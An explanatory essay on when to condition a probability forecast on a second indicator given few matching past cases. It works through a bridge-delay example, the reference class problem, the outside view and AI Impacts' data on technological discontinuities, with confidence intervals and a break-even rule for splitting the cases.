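# Conditioning a forecast on a second indicator when few past cases match

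## Why matching cases run out

Conditioning a forecast means revising the probability of an event after learning another fact about the case. The most direct method is to collect similar past cases, count how often the event happened, and then count again using only the cases that share the new fact. Insurers and hospitals do this with thousands or millions of records. Someone forecasting a war, a large construction project or a sudden advance in a technology may have only a few dozen past cases, and perhaps only a handful or none of them share the new fact.

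In an invented example, a transport ministry is about to build a bridge, and an analyst wants to estimate the chance that it will open more than a year late. She finds 40 comparable bridges, of which 16 opened more than a year late, so she starts at 40%. Then she learns that the main contractor has gone bankrupt and another firm has taken over. The same thing happened on only 5 of the 40 earlier bridges, and 4 of those 5 opened more than a year late. Her estimate would be 80% if she used only those 5 cases.

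The chance that the bridge opens late is probably above 40%, since a change of contractor tends to cause delay. But the 80% comes from only five bridges, four of which opened late. If one of those four had opened on time, the rate would be 60%, and if two had, it would be 40%, the same as the forecaster's starting estimate. One bridge moves the rate among the five by 20 percentage points, and the rate among the forty by 2.5. Five cases can also produce only six rates (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%), so the result could not have been 50% or 65%, whatever the true chance was.

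Each of the 40 bridges is an analogue, a past case similar enough to the present one to inform a forecast about it. The reference class is the whole set of analogues from which the analyst takes a frequency. The overall rate, which many forecasters call the "base rate", is the share of that class in which the event happened, here 40%. The change of contractor is an indicator, an extra fact, known before the outcome, that she can use to divide the cases. It is secondary only in that she applies it after choosing the reference class. The five bridges that share it form one cell. The 35 on which the contractor stayed form another, with 12 late openings and a rate of 34%.

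In the notation of probability, the analyst has gone from P(late) to P(late | new contractor), where the upright bar means "given". The definition of a conditional probability is

P(late | new contractor) = P(late and new contractor) / P(new contractor) = (4/40) / (5/40) = 4/5.

When she conditions in this simple way, the 40 cancels, so the calculation leaves out the other 35 bridges and any information they provide about late bridges in general.

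### How fast the cells empty

One yes/no indicator sorts the cases into two cells, and each further indicator divides every cell in two. So k indicators make 2^k cells, and n cases leave an average of n/2^k per cell. The table below shows this for the 40 bridges. Its last column assumes that each bridge is equally likely to land in any cell.

| Yes/no indicators | Cells | Average cases per cell | Empty cells to expect |
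|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | fewer than 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | fewer than 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | fewer than 0.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.25 | 9 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.6 | 34 |

An engineer could easily name four things that matter to a bridge's schedule. But four two-valued indicators divide 40 bridges into 16 cells, an average of 2.5 per cell. At the overall rate of 40%, that means an average of one late bridge per cell. The analyst would need 640 bridges to have 40 per cell, and a fifth indicator would double that. Four indicators with three values each would make 81 cells.

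Averages also flatter the situation, because indicators seldom divide the cases evenly. If the indicators are unrelated to one another, the number of matching cases is roughly n multiplied by the share of cases that have each one. A change of contractor occurred on one bridge in eight. Add a second fact which is just as rare and the expected number of matches is 40 × 1/8 × 1/8, or about 0.6 of a bridge. And the facts that make a forecaster want to revise tend to be rare ones, since nobody rushes to update on learning that the new bridge, like most bridges, has a site office. So the case in hand usually sits in one of the thin cells. (Related indicators behave differently. If contractors mostly fail in recessions, the cell for "new contractor, recession" will be fuller than the multiplication implies, and the cell for "new contractor, boom" emptier.)

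*Multitudinous outside views*, by a superforecaster (a top performer in a large forecasting tournament), shows how a series of reasonable steps can narrow a comparison group until it contains only the case being forecast. To estimate whether Kim Jong Un will stay alive, one could start with North Korean men of his age. Dictators seem more relevant, and dictators of small countries more relevant still. The final group is dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Qaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, which is "a reference class with no other members".

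Matching cases also run out in careful work. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting textbook, estimates from three years ahead the chance that Joe Biden would still be president on 1 November 2024. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and leaving out the five presidents who had left office before that point gives 49 of 53, or 92%. Actuarial tables for a man of 78 gave about 85%. To account for his age properly, the chapter then separates the ways of leaving office by cause, which leaves few cases for each. Assassins had killed four presidents, 7% of the 58 terms, but only one of the four died later than day 288, which makes 1.7%. The chapter settles by feel on 3.5%, between the two. That is sensible for a single case, but by then the estimate depends more on judgment than on statistics.

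A forecaster who is free to describe the case in any way can also get almost any rate. A commenter on the superforecaster's post points out that N stocks have 2^N subsets, any of which could be the reference class for a forecast about Tesla. Forty bridges have over a trillion subsets. The textbook chapter gives an example from the 2016 US election. An article put Donald Trump in the class of candidates who are good with the media but could never be president, found that no member of the class had ever won, as the description guaranteed, and raised the resulting 0% to 3% because of his polls.

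### Reichenbach's rule and its gaps

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn wrote about it in 1876, in a passage Beck quotes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the forecasting platform Metaculus. Venn thought that more specific classes were better, but that an overly specific class meets "the practical objection arising from insufficient statistics".

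Hans Reichenbach turned this into a rule in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He wrote that a forecaster should choose the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. He held that a probability is a frequency in a long series of cases, so a single bridge has no probability of its own, and the forecaster assigns it the frequency of a class it belongs to. A narrower class reflects more of what she knows about the bridge, but she has to stop narrowing before so few cases remain that their frequency is mostly due to chance.

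This is good advice, but it does not settle whether five bridges are enough for reliable statistics. The analyst can use the rule to decide where to stop only if she already has a standard of reliability, and Reichenbach's formula does not include a minimum number of cases.

The narrowest-class rule also fails when the new case belongs to two narrow classes and neither contains the other. Suppose that 10 of the 40 bridges stood over tidal water and only 2 of those 10 opened late, a rate of 20%. The new bridge will stand over tidal water and has a new contractor, and none of the earlier 40 had both. The contractor class gives 80% and the tidal class gives 20%, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them, even if both classes are large enough to trust. The table is also compatible with any rate from 0 to 100% for bridges with both features. Planners of tidal bridges may allow so much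 slack that a bankruptcy does no harm, or a new contractor may miss the season for working in the water and lose a year.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that replacing Reichenbach's idea of probability with another, such as degree of belief, does not remove this difficulty. The classical interpretation defines probability as a share of equally possible outcomes, and the share depends on how one divides the possibilities. The logical interpretation defines it as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so one has to decide which evidence to include. Those who take probability to be a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result must say which features belong to the set-up, such as whether it includes only this bridge or also this contractor.

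A permissive enough theory of probability as degrees of belief avoids the problem of choosing a reference class. If it requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, she may hold 40% or 80% without choosing a class. Hájek objects that such a theory avoids the problem by giving no guidance, since it offers no reason why either number would be a good one to act on. Once the theory adds a substantive constraint, for instance that beliefs should follow known frequencies, she has to decide which frequencies to follow, which again requires choosing a reference class.

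Hájek thinks that half of the puzzle can be dissolved if we treat probability as conditional from the start, instead of looking for *the* probability that the bridge will be late. The probability is 40% given that it is a bridge of this kind, and 80% given that it also has the new contractor. These figures are compatible, just as a car can have one speed relative to the road and another relative to a lorry in the next lane. But he concedes that the practical half remains, because the analyst must still put one number in her report. This seems right, and the practical half is the one that matters to a forecaster.

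Large amounts of data make the problem easier. An insurer with two ways of grouping a million customers can look at the customers for whom the groupings give different answers, wait a year, and see which was closer. The legal essay *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* likewise proposes choosing a class with methods from model selection, the part of statistics concerned with choosing among competing models. With 40 bridges and 5 matches, there is much less data for making that choice.

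### The outside view, and reasons to leave it

In psychology and business, the advice to begin with the overall rate is called the outside view. It comes from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which argues that decision makers treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Forecasters who take an inside view work from the plan, its obstacles and the progress so far. To take an outside view, they start with the results of similar cases and estimate where the present one falls among them. Lovallo admits in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that the name has caused confusion, because people think it means asking an outsider, when he and Kahneman meant statistical data.

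Their best-known illustration, which *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reprints, is a 1976 project in Israel to write a school curriculum on decision making. After a year's work, the team members wrote down how long they still needed, and their estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took about eight more years. Kahneman attributes the close match to luck and does not count it as evidence for the method, which is fair because it is only one case.

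Retellings of the story tend to leave out Kahneman's next question. He asked how his team compared with the others, and the expert judged it slightly below average in resources and potential. This is a secondary indicator, but nobody in the room could have counted how many of the remembered teams were also slightly below average, or what became of them. Kahneman's later account, *Beware the 'inside view'*, calls the forecast from the class alone a "baseline prediction" and treats it as an anchor for further adjustment. In his example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York should guess that she is of average height for women there. They should guess higher if they then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, but Kahneman does not say how much higher.

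The outside view allows a forecaster to consider what is particular about a case, but people tend to neglect overall rates, which is a good reason to start with them. Beck explains why a forecaster might then move away from the overall rate. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having red hair. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of the past 50 years (Beck's figure is made up), 5% would be a reasonable starting point for next year. But missile tests are political decisions rather than random draws, so a forecaster who knows something about the politics has a reason to use it.

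Beck's real example is inflation in the United States after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Annual inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the last 30, so the overall rate lay between 0 and about 20%, depending on the period. Beck admits that he stayed too close to such figures and missed the surge. The fact that mattered was that a pandemic had shut down much of the world economy, and no year in his table shared it. This gave him good reason to depart from the overall rate, but without matching cases he could not use the table to estimate by how much.

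There is little reason to rely on only the one or two closest matches. Lovallo recalled in an interview that he and the economist Colin Camerer forecast film takings from a reference class of 40 other films, with an average error of 25%. A studio head told him that his own forecasts were off by about 100%, and that he had never used more than two films for comparison. This is an anecdote, and Lovallo's forecasts also drew on budgets and on ratings of how similar the films were, so the larger class does not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

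The analyst with her five bridges has several options. She can ignore the change of contractor and stay at 40%, or split the cases and report the 80% unadjusted. She can shrink the 80% towards the overall rate, moving it further the fewer cases it is based on. She can calculate how many times more often contractors changed on late bridges than on punctual ones, and use that likelihood ratio to update the 40%. She can also keep all 40 bridges and give more weight to those most like hers. If no bridge in the table helps, she can ask bridge builders for their judgement.

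## Defining the event and building the table of past cases

All of these options start from the table of past cases. The bridge analyst's table was easy to build because bridges are easy to count and every one has an opening date. Someone forecasting a sudden advance in a technology has to decide how fast an advance must be to count as sudden, and where one technology stops and the next begins. These decisions can easily double or halve the overall rate, so a forecaster who makes them after seeing the outcomes can choose her answer without realizing it.

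She should first define the event, the unit of counting, the period and the indicator in writing. For the bridges, "late" might mean opening more than a year after the date in the original contract. Two parallel spans might count as one bridge, only bridges begun since 1980 might qualify, and a change of contractor might count only if it came before the planned opening. Then she collects cases and records the outcome and the indicator for each in separate columns. Ideally a colleague who does not know the outcomes fills in the indicator, because people easily remember contractor trouble on a bridge they know opened late. She also notes how she found each case, because without that record nobody can tell later which way the table is biased.

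### What counts as a jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has a good table to practise on. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often a technology had leapt far ahead of its own trend. They call such a leap a discontinuity and measure it by how many years early the progress arrived. They kept adding cases until 2020.

In their example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and 5 years have actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

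discontinuity = (new value − last value) / old yearly rate − years since the last value = (800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95.

If the old trend was exponential, the same calculation can be done with logarithms. A trend growing by a third of a percent a year also adds 2 units to 600 in the first year, but the leap to 800 is then worth ln(800/600) / ln(1.00333) − 5, or about 81 years.

When a jump is measured in years of progress at the previous rate, a small jump in a slow trend can count as a large discontinuity. Rouen Cathedral, finished in 1876, was only about 4 metres taller than the tallest freestanding structure of its day, but this counts as a discontinuity of about 300 years because heights had risen slowly over thousands of years.

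The researchers also had to define the old trend, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out their rules. They treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential when in doubt. They left out any point with fewer than two earlier ones. When progress seemed to have sped up, they generally waited for the third point of the faster run before starting a new trend.

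These rules can decide the result. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) uses the sizes of British warships as a stand-in for ships in general, and these lie closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* is only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

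AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it amounts to at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged it a clear break from a well-formed trend. A forecaster could reasonably choose any of these four events:

| Event | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 10 years or more | 20 | 53% |
| The same, and robust | 16 | 42% |
| Jump of 100 years or more | 15 | 39% |
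| The same, and robust | 12 | 32% |

The unit of counting matters even more. Large robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends, but the average trend had only about 0.001 of them a year, and they made up 1.4% of new data points. Someone who wants to know whether next year's best AI model will break the trend needs the rate per year or per new data point. The 32% is the chance that a trend broke at any time in the period the researchers examined, which was thousands of years for structure heights and the contests of 2010 to 2012 for image recognition.

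The researchers left one kind of jump out of the count on purpose. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives the example of Xootr scooters, whose number in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. By the formula that is infinitely many years of progress at once, and every invention has a first day. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking.)

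### Sorting the trends by type

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for data related to each suggestion. They dropped many suggestions because they couldn't find any, and about fifty had yet to be examined when AI Impacts described the procedure. The study covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, and 15 of the trends had a large discontinuity.

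The indicator is the type of metric, which the researchers coded by subject and by how close the metric comes to the purpose of the work. By subject, a technical metric concerns a basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light source, and a product metric concerns something people use. A few metrics describe a whole industry or society. By closeness to purpose, a feature is good to have but far from the whole purpose, like the size of a ship. A performance proxy comes close to the purpose, like the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day. A value proxy also takes account of costs.

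| Type of metric | Trends | With a large discontinuity | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Technical feature | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Other types | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| All | 38 | 15 | 39% |

A plausible reason for the pattern is that a builder who cares about one feature can get a great deal of it by giving up others. In the First World War the Germans built a gun that could shell Paris from 75 miles away, with shells that rose about 25 miles. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and needed its barrel replaced often. Grace, one of the study's main researchers, suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth having. Designers have less room for such trades when the metric is close to what they want overall. Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when people work harder on them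 directly.

But Grace presents the metric types as one of several patterns in the finished data. Discontinuities were also more common after 1800, in trends about the size of objects, in speeds across the Atlantic, and when Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the Victorian engineer who designed the *Great Eastern*, was "somehow involved". The last item is at least mostly a joke, but it illustrates a real problem. With 38 trends and enough candidate facts, some fact will by chance separate the trends that jumped from the rest.

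Another of her patterns may depend on the outcome it would be used to predict. All ten trends whose shape looked sometimes linear and sometimes exponential had discontinuities, about twice the rate among the trends with a steady shape. But a discontinuity can itself make a curve look as if it has changed shape, so a forecaster could not always have seen this indicator beforehand.

### Eleven trends from five subjects

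Matching the study's list of individual jumps to its totals shows which product features make up the 11. Four are records of structure height, three are speeds for crossing the Atlantic, two are measures of the size of the *Great Eastern*, and the other two are bridge span and altitude.

Some of these eleven cases come from the same event, so they are not all separate pieces of evidence. The Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC, is a large discontinuity in three of the height trends, because for a long time the tallest structure ever built was also the tallest freestanding one and the tallest still in existence. Columbus's second voyage also appears three times, since a message, a passenger and a military payload would all have crossed on the same ship. The study's 88 discontinuities of ten years or more come from 63 events. Grace puts more weight on the number of events because one can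 define arbitrarily many similar trends.

The forecaster could instead count each subject once. Two of the five product features without a large jump are measures of British warships, which belong with the *Great Eastern*. That leaves at most eight subjects, and five of them (63%) had a large jump. The rate hardly changes, but it now rests on half as many cases. The usual effect of overlap is to make the forecaster far too sure of a rate that may still be about right.

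### Trends chosen for their jumps

The way cases are selected can bias the rate. The researchers looked for discontinuities, and AI Impacts describes the collection as "heavily skewed" towards them. The 39% is therefore at best a loose upper limit for technological trends in general. Even among these 38, the true rate could be higher, because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed earlier jumps.

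The number of past cases found depends heavily on the search. In 2018 AI Impacts wrote of an "extremely low base rate" and had verified about five discontinuities of more than ten years. Two years later it had 88. Grace says she had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few. The group then received better suggestions, and by calculating the size of every jump it found many that nobody would have noticed on a graph. The increase came from changes in the search, so neither figure directly measures how often technologies jump.

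Selection probably did not raise every row of the table equally, so the comparison between types may be biased too. People who nominate a record-breaking tower or ship are usually pointing to a feature that jumped. The researchers then looked at related quantities that nobody had nominated. With nuclear weapons, for example, the energy released per weight of explosive jumped by about 7,000 years, while the cost-effectiveness of explosives showed no clear jump. If features tended to enter the table by nomination, and other types because they were related to those features, part of the gap between 69% and 0% comes from how the cases were found. Likelihood ratios can correct for some kinds of selection, but only if somebody recorded how each case entered the table, which is the purpose of the analyst's extra note.

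### A case that fits two cells

Even a perfect table is of little use if the forecaster cannot tell which row the new case belongs to. Suppose the new case is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each AI model that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The index could be classed as a product feature, which has a rate of 69%, or as a product performance proxy, which has a rate of 0%.

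One way to decide is to look at how the researchers coded the most similar past case, and here that is chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose almost in a straight line, with no jump of more than ten years. The most notable jump was about four years, in 2008, when the association began testing on faster computers at the same time as a strong new program appeared. (In its 2018 discussion of AGI, AI Impacts dates the jump to 2007 and makes it a bit over five years. With a threshold of five years, chess would have been a yes on one page and a no on the other.)

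AI Impacts does not state which type it assigned to chess ratings. By the study's own definitions they look like a performance proxy, because a chess program's purpose is to win games. If the researchers agreed, chess is one of the six zeros. If they called it a product feature, moving it would make the rows 11 of 15 and 0 of 7. Reclassifying one past case therefore has little effect on the table, but the forecast depends entirely on how the new case is classified.

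The capabilities index is harder to classify than chess. Companies that build general-purpose models want them to do well at a wide range of tasks, and a score combined from many tests comes fairly close to that purpose. But customers buy models to get work done, and a model can improve more at tests than at work. For them, the index is more like a ship's tonnage. Performance proxy seems the better fit, though not by a wide margin. A forecaster who thinks it twice as likely to be the right code could average the rates for the two codes with those weights, which gives 2/3 × 0% + 1/3 × 69% = 23%. Six trends cannot show that a chance is zero, however, and shrinking the 0% towards the overall rate would raise the estimate.

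She could also ignore metric types and use only AI trends. The study has two, chess and image recognition, and Grace notes that this is not very many. Neither had a ten-year discontinuity.

### A sample from a ready-made list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by letting other people choose the cases. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. The list includes aviation, nuclear technology, candles, condoms and roller coasters. He read briefly about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He decided that 19 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

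He gave up precision to get this. Many of the technologies have no single metric and no calculation in years, so he judged by eye which jumps were big. To compare his figure with AI Impacts', he assumed that about a third of the 12 would prove large and robust after a proper investigation. That leaves about 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts picked. He also thought the stricter test excluded some real jumps for lack of good data, such as the fall in book prices after printing reached Europe.

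A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the calculation was reasonable but the result might be too high. The two projects had eight subjects in common, and Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big. AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three, so 43% of his plausibly big cases would hold up, rather than a third. Sempere answered, correctly, that the difference means little with so few cases. If the true share were 32%, three successes in eight would occur 27% of the time and two in eight 28%.

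The researcher also worried that some entries were broader than others. Robotics is a whole field, while the condom is a single product, and a field containing many technologies should be more likely to have a jump somewhere. Sempere labelled each entry on his list broad or narrow and found big jumps in 24% of both groups, though medium jumps were more common in the broad group (29% against 10%). The percentages fit 5 big jumps among 21 broad entries and 7 among 29 narrow ones. One more big jump in the broad group would raise its share to 29%, and one fewer would lower it to 19%. The check therefore shows no sign of the effect for big jumps, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Sempere also added the labels afterwards, partly by feel.

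In another discussion, a critic accepted 24% as a fair estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history. He objected to using it for a jump at one particular moment, such as when AI reaches human level, because that must be less likely. He then went through the 12 big cases and asked what had jumped. Petroleum use shot up after 1850, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and it does not show a jump in people's ability to heat their homes. The kind of transistor now used in computer chips was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and another reader cited data in which computation per dollar kept rising at its old rate when this transistor appeared. The critic thought aviation and copying DNA by polymerase chain reaction looked like jumps from nothing to something, which AI Impacts excludes. He was more willing to accept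 printing, and leaned towards accepting rockets and aluminium.

He admitted that he knew little about most of these technologies, so his verdicts should not replace Sempere's. But his question is worth asking about any table. Unless the forecaster names the metric first, two people can agree on every historical fact and still disagree about whether the event happened.

One reader made a more basic objection. He thought the idea of a discontinuity was nearly useless, because someone who searches enough archives can find a quantity that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval. He pointed out that coronavirus case counts follow a smooth curve, yet few people experienced the pandemic as gradual. He would rather know whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships improved gradually, for example, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs.

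Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for smooth lines, and if he had, his 12 in 50 would be too low. He added that radar did take a large organisation by surprise, because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. This answers the charge of bias, but the reader's point about what to count still stands. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic put the speed of a short message more than 2,000 years ahead of trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable stopped working within weeks. A forecaster who cares about disruption should define the event as disruption, even though she will have fewer figures and more arguments about how to code each case.

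### Where other indicators might come from

Such cases can also be divided by facts other than metric type. Korzekwa (2022) offers several in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, drawing on his work on the same study. He noticed that the first version of a new technology is usually almost useless, and that progress is often faster afterwards. Lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one. Experts are often still arguing about which methods will work when somebody gets one to work. For example, the teams racing to build the first laser mostly did not expect the winning design to be viable.

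He presents these as impressions he had not checked rigorously. Most of his examples began as candidates for discontinuities, and he thought there was roughly a 50% chance that at least one of the four was mostly wrong. He also gives counterexamples. The first nuclear weapon was far from useless, and computer hardware improved at a remarkably steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology.

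A forecaster turning these patterns into columns in her table can drop two of them immediately, because nobody can observe how poor the first version is, or how fast it improves, until the advance has happened. She can observe expert disagreement and a recent run of smaller advances beforehand. But Korzekwa collected these patterns from successes, and experts also disagree about methods that fail. To learn whether disagreement is a useful sign, the forecaster would also have to code it for technologies that did not advance.

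The effect of the run of smaller advances on the forecast also depends on how she defined the event. Korzekwa was often surprised to find that fast progress just before a famous invention had shrunk or eliminated the measured discontinuity. For instance, explosives produced intense flashes of light before the laser did, and an earlier syphilis drug, called a "magic bullet", came before penicillin. A run of smaller advances could therefore raise the chance of a major advance while lowering the chance of a large discontinuity.

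A reader of a forum copy of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* dismissed the approach as "mistaking hindsight for wisdom", arguing that nobody would have thought of plotting the yield of explosives until nuclear weapons had made it interesting. Another reader agreed that AGI has no precedent, but found it a "pretty wild claim" that people should therefore learn nothing from history. The complaint about explosives is fair, and it applies to much of AI Impacts' table. A forecaster can easily avoid this problem in a new forecast by writing down beforehand which metric she will follow and what size of jump will count.

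## Deciding whether to split the cases by the indicator

Once the forecaster knows which row of the table the new case belongs in, she can use the rate for that row or for the whole table. For a jump of 100 years or more in a new product performance proxy, AI Impacts' table gives a rate of 0% based on the six trends of that type, or 39% based on all the trends (15 of 38).

### What six cases can show

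If performance proxies jump as often as the other trends, the chance that none of the six would jump is (23/38)^6, or about 5%. That would be unusual, but someone who looks at several rows of a table should expect to find something unusual in one of them. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of no jumps in six trends would be 26%, and if it were 10%, the chance would be 53%.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. An exact interval comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count in n independent cases. When the count is zero, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which a count of zero would have a 2.5% chance:

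(1 − p)^6 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/6) = 0.46.

The interval runs from 0 to 46%, so it includes the overall rate of 39%. The usual shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, is useless here because the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when the observed rate is zero. A forecaster who used it would be certain of a zero rate after six cases.

| Cell | Count | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
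|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges with a new contractor | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28 to 99% |
| Performance proxies | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0 to 46% |
| AI trends (chess and image recognition) | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0 to 84% |
| Product features | 11 of 16 | 69% | 41 to 89% |
| Product features, each subject counted once | 5 of 8 | 63% | 24 to 91% |

Only the row for all 16 product features has an interval that excludes its table's overall rate, and it does so by two percentage points. The Pyramid of Djoser appears three times in that row. If each subject is counted once, the interval includes the overall rate of 39%.

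The cells' true rates may still differ from the overall rate. The interval for performance proxies also includes 5%, and if the true rate were 5%, six trends would usually show no jump. With so few cases, the forecaster cannot tell whether the rates differ greatly or not at all.

Doctors often use a quicker calculation called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for n above 30. The rule starts from (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the true rate. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

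With six cases, p is not small and the approximation fails. The rule gives 50%, while the exact solution of the same equation is 39.3%. With two cases, the rule gives 150%. The rule also puts the whole 5% on one side, whereas the two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises its upper end to 46% for six cases. A forecast should not depend on which convention is used, but the overall rate is 39.5%, which the one-sided bound just excludes and the two-sided interval comfortably includes.

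Even where the rule of three is accurate, it gives an upper bound, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The bound is 1.8%, but the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Anyone who used the bound as an estimate would conclude that the new agent was twelve times as dangerous as the old one, even though it had caused no serious reactions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* likewise warns that decision makers who use the rule to compare treatments may mix methods and reach incoherent assessments.

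The upper bound is not always the cautious choice either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2%, while using the observed rate of zero would have made it certain. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with expert advice to get an average expected false-positive rate, which put her chance at about 5%.

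### The break-even gap

The forecaster needs to know which estimate is likely to be closer to the cell's true rate, p. The cell contains n cases, and the whole class contains N cases and has a true rate of q.

The outcome of one yes/no case has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent cases divides the variance by n. The cell's own rate is right on average, so its mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the truth, is

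p(1 − p)/n.

If she uses the overall rate instead, her error has two parts. The observed overall rate differs from q by chance, and q differs from p because the cell is different from the class. The chance part averages zero, so the squares of the two parts simply add up:

q(1 − q)/N + (p − q)².

Splitting pays when the cell's error is the smaller of the two. If both rates are near 40%, then p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are both about 0.24, and the condition becomes

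(p − q)² > 0.24 × (1/n − 1/N).

For a class of 38, this gives the following thresholds.

| Cases in the cell | Typical error of the cell's own rate | True gap above which splitting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 points | 27 points |
| 6 | 20 points | 18 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 13 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 8 points |

With six cases, the cell's own rate is the better estimate only if the indicator moves the true rate from 40% to below 22% or above 58%. For the bridge analyst, with 5 cases out of 40, the break-even gap is about 20 points. She should use the five bridges alone only if she thinks a new contractor raises the true chance of a late opening above 60%.

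The thresholds are somewhat lower when the cell's rate is far from 50%, because chance then affects that rate less. For the six performance proxies, the two errors are equal when the true rate is about 24%, which is 15 points from the overall rate.

The calculation treats the two estimates as independent, but the six trends in the cell are also among the 38 in the class, so they bring the overall rate closer to their own. A gap of 18 points between the cell and the whole class is therefore a gap of 22 points between the cell and the other 32 trends. For a cell of 20 trends, a gap of 8 points becomes 16.

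The condition applies to the true gap, not the observed one. Even if an indicator had no effect, the rate in a cell of six cases would typically differ from the overall rate by about 18 points, which is also the break-even gap. The two are equal for any cell size because the same formula gives both. An observed gap is therefore weak evidence unless it is well above the break-even gap. The rate for the performance proxies is 39 points below the overall rate, about twice the break-even gap, which is suggestive. But the forecaster noticed that row partly because it was extreme, and the evidence would be stronger if she had predicted a large gap before counting.

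### Arguments for always using the narrower class

There is a reasonable argument for always splitting the cases. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision if the decision maker updates her probabilities correctly. It therefore seems wrong for the analyst to keep using 40% despite knowing about the new contractor.

Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone who must act now picks the action with the highest expected value. Someone who can first learn a fact picks the best action for each possible result. She could pick the same action whatever she learned, and would then do just as well as the person who acted at once. So she can never expect to do worse, and she expects to do better if some result would change her choice.

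Suppose the ministry can hire a ferry for £3 million, and that a late bridge without a ferry costs £5 million. Hiring is worthwhile when the chance of a late opening is above 60%. If the chance is 40%, the ministry doesn't hire one, and its expected cost is £2 million. Now suppose it can first learn whether the contractor has changed, which happens on one bridge in eight. The chance of a late opening is 80% with a new contractor and 34.3% otherwise. The ministry would then hire the ferry only after a change, and its expected cost would fall to 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.343 × 5, or about £1.88 million.

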